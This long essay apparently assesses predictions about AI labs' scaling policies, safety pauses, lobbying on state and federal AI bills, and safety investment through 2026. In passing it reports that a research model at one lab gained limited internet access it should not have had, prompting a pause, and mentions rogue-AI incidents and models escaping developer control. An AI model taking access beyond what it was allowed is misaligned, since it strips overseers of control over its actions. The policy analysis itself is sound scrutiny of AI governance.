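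Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. GovAI calls it the most significant update so far. It replaces the pause commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" in which the company sets itself goals, and a promise of regular reports on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has the same structure.

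Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the previous version let Anthropic follow a careless competitor across a danger threshold. Under the new version, Anthropic was willing to cross first unless others had explicitly agreed not to. He thought announcing this was more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later, but he still considered the change a broken promise.

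### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and pushed for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took "significant responsibility" for it. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have thought the company was making it impossible to back out later ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and he said Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

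Karnofsky's main practical argument was about security. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy gave few details about what would follow, but people generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. He didn't think Anthropic should slow down that much.

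Anthropic removed the clause when it looked likely to force a pause. Critics had predicted this, but Karnofsky thought the company would have been wrong to pause on those terms. He also thought the threat of a pause made it harder to assess risk honestly, because the company would have to stop unless staff could show that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the standard.

He also did not think a pause would persuade anyone. In the politics of early 2026, he wrote, a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would "look deluded and over-alarmist", while other developers would speed up and find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. He argued that the leader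 in a race is in the best position to propose a draw.

Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that he had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. His earlier writing partly supports this, since it mentions escape clauses for when competitors rush ahead. But he had also described commitments under which, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", so a reader could reasonably have expected a pause.

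Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause. He had a private document describing when one might be right, but he did not trust anyone to write the conditions well enough to bind Anthropic to them. Habryka asked him to publish the document. A public version would let outsiders check Anthropic's actions against it, even if the company remained free to ignore it.

He also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of this kind of policy. Nothing since February has contradicted this forecast, though he gave no deadline.

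### What employees had said

Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was a commitment they could not later back out of. The conversations arose from the dispute over pushing the frontier. Employees told him that the scaling policy, unlike any vague promise about the frontier, was explicit and that he should hold them to it. As he recalls, nobody said it would apply only if competitors adopted something similar. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent.

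He also says he told many of them that no company could protect its weights against state-backed hackers, so people should expect Anthropic to change its ASL-4 security rules before it had to meet them. By his account, they dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security chief. If he remembers correctly, this was a better forecast than his position in the market, because he also predicted how Anthropic would avoid the pause. He named Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, as someone who could confirm his complaints.

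As written evidence, Habryka quoted Hubinger's reply to a critic who complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger said the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy takes". In 2026 he said he had been defending the clarity of the text, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

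Habryka has the stronger argument. Hubinger describes the text accurately, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and that depended on whether the company would keep the clause. Hubinger now says people should put less faith in these policies, because he had always expected them to work by becoming regulation, which now looks very unlikely.

One commenter told Habryka that his view of these policies had "aged better than mine" and planned to explain the mistake at greater length, but added that this did not mean agreeing with everything Habryka was now saying. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, since the commenter was comparing the two of them in an earlier post and Greenblatt had debated the subject with Habryka in October 2023.

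Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. Karnofsky was surprised by how few people had given specifics about who promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises. Habryka's account of a dozen conversations is the most detailed answer, but it contains few names and dates.

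### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. On 30 November he announced measures at Anthropic that included delaying the training of its latest model and holding back general releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with the training delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the hold on releases. OpenAI had already paused some of its work twice that year.

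| Lab | When | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model |
| Anthropic | From November, with no end date | General release of new frontier models |
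| Anthropic | 14 days after training each new frontier model | Use of that model to improve later ones |

The hold on general releases, like the earlier delay of the Mythos-class models, reduces sales but does less to slow research, because a company can keep using a model internally while withholding it from release.

Anthropic delayed training to improve its security and alignment, which it had decided were not yet good enough for its next models. Amodei said the delay did not follow an incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI's September pause did follow an incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI said it now ran its frontier training without live internet access. Axios reported the August pause together with OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules.

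A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI had slowed down by about as much as Anthropic. Judging by the dates, OpenAI appears to have slowed down somewhat less. Its pauses of two weeks and eleven days total about three and a half weeks, and the August pause covered only part of its training. But OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, whereas Anthropic's research continued during its delay.

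### What six weeks is worth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland reports that in the median result, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because only the pretraining run waits. Researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run can use those improvements when it starts.

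Lifland expects the 14-day wait to slow AI progress more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. In his median estimate, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait would apply to each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. The estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Amodei has promised the wait only "as an experiment".

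Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short 14 days is. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. He now thinks he should have written 85. Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks.

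Some readers asked whether Anthropic had given up anything. One suggested that it might have recently finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. A third thought Anthropic was giving up more than training time, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Nobody outside the company yet knows how it would otherwise have used its computers.

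Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped after the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that they were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85. The company's managers therefore did not have to defend a falling share price. Investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss, perhaps because they thought the delay was trivial or that better security made the company worth more.

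The reaction is also evidence about Karnofsky's argument that pausing would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day. In the political climate of late 2026, a short delay by a company near the front evidently did not embarrass it. Karnofsky was writing nine months earlier about something much more drastic, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that Anthropic had more room to slow down than his argument implied.

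### Mowshowitz's promise

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead in almost every case where stopping was expensive. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic made an extended and costly pause, and asked readers to remind him if he forgot.

The training delay probably does not meet that test. Whether six weeks is "extended" is debatable, but there is little evidence that the delay hurt the lab. The shares rose, research continued, and the median forecast is that dangerous capabilities will arrive two or three days later. The hold on general releases could become a stronger case because it has no end date. If it lasts for many months while competitors sell better models, Mowshowitz should concede.

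In his response of 2 December, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also called the standard it offers its competitors "woefully inadequate". These remarks don't amount to an admission of error, which his April promise doesn't yet require him to make.

Another remark he had made in April fits the delay better. He saw "a lot more hope" in a lab taking a particular stand now than in one promising to take a stand later. Anthropic had just kept its position against the Department of War while abandoning its promise to pause, and in November it again acted on a decision made at the time, without a binding rule.

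### Which delay counts for which prediction

Habryka's market was about a pause that Anthropic's own rules forced on it. The November delay looks similar, since it is due to last more than a month and one of its main purposes is to protect model weights. But Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments nine months earlier, so it decided for itself that its safeguards weren't good enough, and it will also decide when they are. Hubinger could have claimed he was right if those commitments had still been in force and had caused the delay.

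A company that chooses when to pause can pick a time when pausing does it little harm, perhaps between two large training runs. A pause required by a rule starts when a model crosses a threshold, even if a competitor has just released something better. Critics of the policy mostly predicted what Anthropic would do in that situation, so a delay that Anthropic scheduled itself can't show whether they were wrong.

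OpenAI's September pause shows that a lab will stop for eleven days when one of its own models gets access it shouldn't have. Few critics had denied this, since a company has ordinary reasons not to lose control of its systems. The pause doesn't show whether a lab would stop in the harder case, when there has been no incident and the evidence that its next model will be dangerous is uncertain.

The LessWrong user aysja expected Anthropic to keep scaling unless the evidence of danger was unequivocal. In November, Anthropic put off a major training run without any such evidence, which counts against the most cynical views of the company. But it kept developing more capable models, so aysja's forecast was partly right.

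Amodei has also replaced the old commitment with a much looser one. He still opposes a halt, but writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders could at least partly check the capability tests and safeguards that the 2023 commitment depended on, but they could not tell if the company broke the new promise, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

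| Who | When | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | October 2023 | There is a reasonable chance that security commitments will make Anthropic pause | Not borne out |
| Habryka | October 2023 | Those commitments will not make Anthropic pause | Borne out |
| Reader of Hubinger's post | October 2023 | Competition will discourage any company from pausing alone | Borne out |
| Trader on Manifold | After October 2023 | Anthropic will pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on | Too early to say |
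| Habryka, as he remembers it | Before February 2026 | Anthropic will change its ASL-4 security rules before it has to meet them | Borne out |
| aysja | Before February 2026 | Anthropic will keep scaling unless the evidence of danger is unequivocal | Partly borne out |
| Karnofsky | February 2026 | No leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy | Too early to say |
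| Mowshowitz | April 2026 | Anthropic will cite competitors and go ahead whenever stopping is expensive | Too early to say |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Anthropic will wait until January to pretrain its next model | Too early to say |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that it can't build AI safely | Cannot be resolved |

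## Predictions about lobbying and regulation

Many supporters of voluntary safety policies hoped governments would make them compulsory, since a company can't repeal a law the way Anthropic could drop its own promise to pause. Critics expected the labs to use their influence to keep any such law weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken positions on bills in several American states, Congress and the European Union, often in public letters.

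### What each side expected in 2023

Paul Christiano wrote in October 2023 that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would properly oversee the companies that did. But he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, because legislators could improve on what companies already did and serious precautions would come to seem normal. He said he was no expert on this, and that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

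Evan Hubinger hoped that governments would base "hard regulation" on the labs' policies. He argued that voluntary commitments have historically been one of the best ways to shape such regulation, because once most companies accept a standard, a government has an obvious way to deal with the few that don't. But he was very worried that the plan could fail at any step.

Siméon Campos thought governments would copy policies like Anthropic's, which listed dangerous abilities to test for but set no numerical limit on risk. He wanted companies instead to state how much risk they would accept, for instance a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity, and then prove that they were below that limit. He expected the labs to "push hard for the misleading version", arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or help foreign rivals. He thought policymakers would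 probably accept it because the details that separate a strong policy from a weak one are hard for them to judge.

Hubinger and Campos could both be right, if the labs' policies became law in a weak form.

### SB 1047

The first big test was a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to comply.

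In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, narrow whistleblower protections and stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would instead be liable if its model caused a catastrophe, and a court would consider the quality of its safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

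A critic on LessWrong found this hard to interpret charitably. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how to write a good safety plan, so the state shouldn't prescribe one, but it also argued that a company's liability should depend on how good its plan was. The two claims are compatible, since a court looking back at a disaster knows more than an official trying to prevent one. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent the kind of disaster Anthropic's founders said they were most worried about, which would be so large that no company could pay for it.

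Legislators made many of the changes in August. They removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The same day OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

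OpenAI acted much as the critics had predicted. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, a stricter rule than anything in SB 1047. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

Anthropic's role is harder to judge, because it first weakened the bill and then mildly favoured it. Its defenders can argue that the amendments gave the bill a better chance and that Amodei's letter made it easier for Newsom to sign. Critics can argue that the company removed the parts most likely to restrain it and got credit for accepting the rest. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can find out how the weakened version would have worked.

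### SB 53, New York and Illinois

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The company therefore sacrificed little by supporting the bill, though it gave up the freedom to stop those practices quietly and broke with trade groups that opposed the bill.

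OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have let the company choose its regulator. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode was working on the bill, later said that OpenAI had sent him a subpoena that covered his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it was trying to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had funded its critics. That explains its questions about Encode's donors better than its request for messages about a state bill.

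New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had no official position but complained that the bill was too broad and could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical breaches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments lowered the fines and removed the ban on risky releases. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke well of the law and called for a federal one.

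Illinois went a step further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The auditors check whether developers comply with their own policies (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it was modelled on the California and New York laws.

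The labs had disagreed about a different Illinois bill that spring. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for deaths and losses on a very large scale if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. SB 3444 was clearly not a stronger rule, so OpenAI's support for it is some of the best evidence for the critics' prediction.

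### Europe

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe started before the labs had written scaling policies. In 2022, the company told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system", according to documents that *Time* obtained. That category would have brought much heavier obligations under the AI Act. The final act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, an outcome that other companies also wanted. It sets separate duties for these models, with extra ones for the most capable.

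Developers can show that they meet those duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Within two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign it, while Meta refused. The code requires signatories to have a safety framework and to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted a rule stronger than California's, but only after the act had passed and when refusing would have meant proving compliance another way.

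### What became law and what did not

The supporters' forecast that governments would adopt the labs' policies was partly right. In 2023 Anthropic wrote its safety framework voluntarily. By 2026 California required companies of its size to have one, and Illinois had ordered them to pay someone to check it. Holden Karnofsky has observed that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do, which is roughly how Christiano expected the policies to help.

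Governments did not adopt the "if-then" part of the policies. No American law names a capability at which a developer has to stop, and the European code leaves developers to set their own standard for acceptable risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do require developers to follow their frameworks. But SB 53 wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, because a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

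Campos was largely right about what legislators would accept, since none of these laws sets a numerical limit on risk. He was less accurate about the labs. Anthropic did support the weak version in California, and Amodei argued that a pause was unrealistic and would help authoritarian states. But OpenAI often preferred no state law to a weak one, and Anthropic began asking for stronger rules in 2026.

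### Overriding state law

Both labs have said they would prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, but they have disagreed about what should happen until a federal standard exists.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation, with no federal rules to replace it. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* that June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a December executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money.

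Anthropic published its own plan for federal AI regulation in June 2026. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that preemption (federal law overriding state law) "should be surgical", with states still able to regulate matters such as child safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

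The plan went well beyond SB 53. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking a lenient one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

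In an accompanying essay, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic had previously asked for so little. Safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and collecting data about jobs. He wrote that these measures were "not enough" but had seemed like all that was possible. The supporters' case depends on this explanation, because it implies that a safety-motivated lab will ask for more when it thinks it can get more.

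### What the labs and their leaders spend

In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took, so the increase doesn't support either prediction.

Their political donations differ much more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found Leading the Future, a group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

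In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. The donation was more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI told its staff it would not fund such groups itself.

These sums predate most of the campaign for the November midterms, so they are minimum figures. The Brockmans gave their own money, and some OpenAI employees disagree with them. But when a company's president spends $25 million to defeat supporters of state regulation, that is relevant to a prediction about how its leaders would use their influence. Anthropic's donation is evidence for the labs' supporters, since the company paid to elect people who might regulate it. It may also have wanted allies in Congress or rules that would hurt its rivals more, and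 the donation can't show which motive mattered most.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. A spokesperson said it represented the framework the company had been promoting since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Many of the company's usual allies were appalled, and Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

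Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

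The draft also departed from the June framework in its rules for evaluators. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had proposed a rating and assignment system in June to prevent this kind of competition.

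Anthropic's draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, as would the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a suspension order harder to get than under existing law. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Clark, thinks AI might be fully improving itself by next year.

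Hashim also credited the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. The draft required outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not, so by the test Anthropic had set in June it was stricter than California's law in one respect. But if Calvin is right about blocking a model, which is the power a government would need most in an emergency, the draft failed that test.

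One explanation is that Anthropic was afraid of the government. The Trump administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and a requirement to go to court protects a developer from officials with a grudge. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everybody. A fear of political abuse is reasonable, and a lab without commercial interests might share it. But such a lab could have asked for a quick appeal after a model was blocked, which would have limited the abuse without leaving a dangerous model available in the meantime.

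Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes. Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had asked for too little, even as a compromise.

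### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei listed five things that a federal law should contain:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as employees
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a way to pace the development of frontier models

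Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

The essay and the leaked draft both call for outside evaluation, but they take opposite positions on state law. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. The speed limits also go much further than anything in the draft, since they would apply before anyone had shown that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

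Cimino's explanation accounts for part of the difference. Amodei first wrote about pacing in September, so the company may not have had time to turn the idea into legal text. But Anthropic already had a position on state law in June, and the October draft contradicted it. Either the drafters were not following the company's stated policy, or the company was prepared to give up more in private than it said in public.

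The essay might therefore show that Anthropic listened to its critics, or that it is easier to be bold in an essay than in a bill. A revised draft would help settle this, particularly if it let states go further and gave the government a practical way to stop a model. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", so the company may also have to decide how much to lobby for rules that few others want.

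### Who misjudged the politics

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued about what three years of weak regulation had shown. Karnofsky granted that political will to slow AI down had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for responsible scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more against the people who had called for an immediate pause, because their plan had required more political will than his.

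Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. The alternative he had in mind was regulation that would slow development directly, such as liability for harm, taxes on chips, licences or limits on new data centres. He thought such measures had attracted more interest than rules triggered by dangerous capabilities, and cited the liability provisions in SB 1047, calls by Senator Bernie Sanders and others for a halt to data centre construction, and the EU's AI Act. He said he had never seen a serious proposal for turning if-then commitments into law. He estimated that political support for slowing AI was about where he had expected or slightly higher.

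Karnofsky said Habryka was unfairly comparing a long list of possible measures with one narrow policy. If both sides had to name a specific goal, he said, SB 53 and the European code contained significant parts of the scaling policies, while explicit attempts to slow AI down had made no progress.

Karnofsky's view has held up better on the laws that have passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a senator's call for a moratorium isn't a law. But the laws that passed enact only the least demanding part of Karnofsky's plan, and neither side of the disagreement can cite an American law that would make a lab stop.

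They also disagreed about how much talent and money the strategy had used. Habryka estimated that about 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and money had gone into testing models and writing commitments, when more of those people could have been explaining the danger to politicians. Others in the discussion thought he was exaggerating. He withdrew a claim that most of Anthropic's safety work had been organised around its scaling policy, and put that share at 15 to 20 percent. A modest success like SB 53 would be enough to justify the strategy if it used few of the community's resources, but would be a poor result if it used anywhere near 60 percent of them.

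Weak political will is also somewhat stronger evidence against Anthropic's supporters than against advocates of a pause. The advocates had little money and no place in policy discussions, so they were likely to fail even if their policy was a good one. Anthropic's supporters had claimed that a leading lab would have unusual influence over legislators, and that claim looks worse if the lab couldn't create the political will it needed. One reader told Karnofsky that a company can influence political will, and that there might have been more of it if Amodei had spent those years telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

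AI safety has since come to matter much more to politicians, according to Hashim, after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI and warnings of disaster from lab employees. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that voters in the midterms sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders have called for an AI bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could still veto the bill.

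This weakens Karnofsky's argument, because the appetite for regulation, which he found lacking in February, had grown considerably by November. It doesn't clearly support Habryka's, since frightening incidents seem to have changed more minds than advocacy did. Karnofsky had also said he didn't consider the matter settled. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027, the labs' frameworks may give it a starting point, as Christiano hoped. But nobody will know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the frameworks, so his prediction that they would make effective regulation more likely can't be resolved.

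| Prediction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters: the lab will back rules that bind itself | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| Critics: the lab will try to weaken binding rules | Borne out | Partly borne out |
| Supporters: safety frameworks like the lab's will become law | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Christiano, October 2023: voluntary policies like the lab's will make effective regulation more likely | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |
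| Campos, October 2023: the lab will push for a weak version of such laws | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |

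## Predictions about safety investment and a race to the top

Until a law requires every developer to take precautions, safety-motivated labs can improve the rest of the industry mainly by example. Supporters predicted that these labs would put unusually large resources into safety and that competitors would copy them. Critics expected safety's share of a lab's resources to shrink as the lab grew, and competitors to copy only its products. Neither side said how much would count as unusually large. OpenAI once promised a specific figure for itself, and that promise is the easiest part of the dispute to check.

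### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power).

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said it never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then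 disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could defend its record. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a share of 1 to 2 percent was on schedule. But few readers in 2023 would have understood the promise that way, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year, so the prediction that Superalignment would get its computing power did not come true. OpenAI could still show by July 2027 that its other alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) has received the full amount. That amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, is probably a small fraction of what it uses today.

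Critics blame commercial pressure for this kind of failure, but Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever voted against him. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said there had been trouble from the beginning, which fits the critics' explanation better.

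In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible merit in spreading the researchers across OpenAI's research arm, though he agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can test it earlier. Altman and Brockman defended a similar approach after Leike left, and emphasised testing models in development over theories about future ones. People can reasonably disagree about which kind of safety work is more useful, but that disagreement doesn't explain why OpenAI refused to give the team chips while the team still existed.

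### Departures over safety

Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) report that he also told the remaining employees he was counting on them to change the culture. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. He estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of such AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

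Not all of them left in protest. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and that OpenAI had supported such work. He and Leike both went to Anthropic, so one safety-motivated lab gained some of the staff the other lost. The critics' prediction fits OpenAI in 2024 better than it fits the two labs combined.

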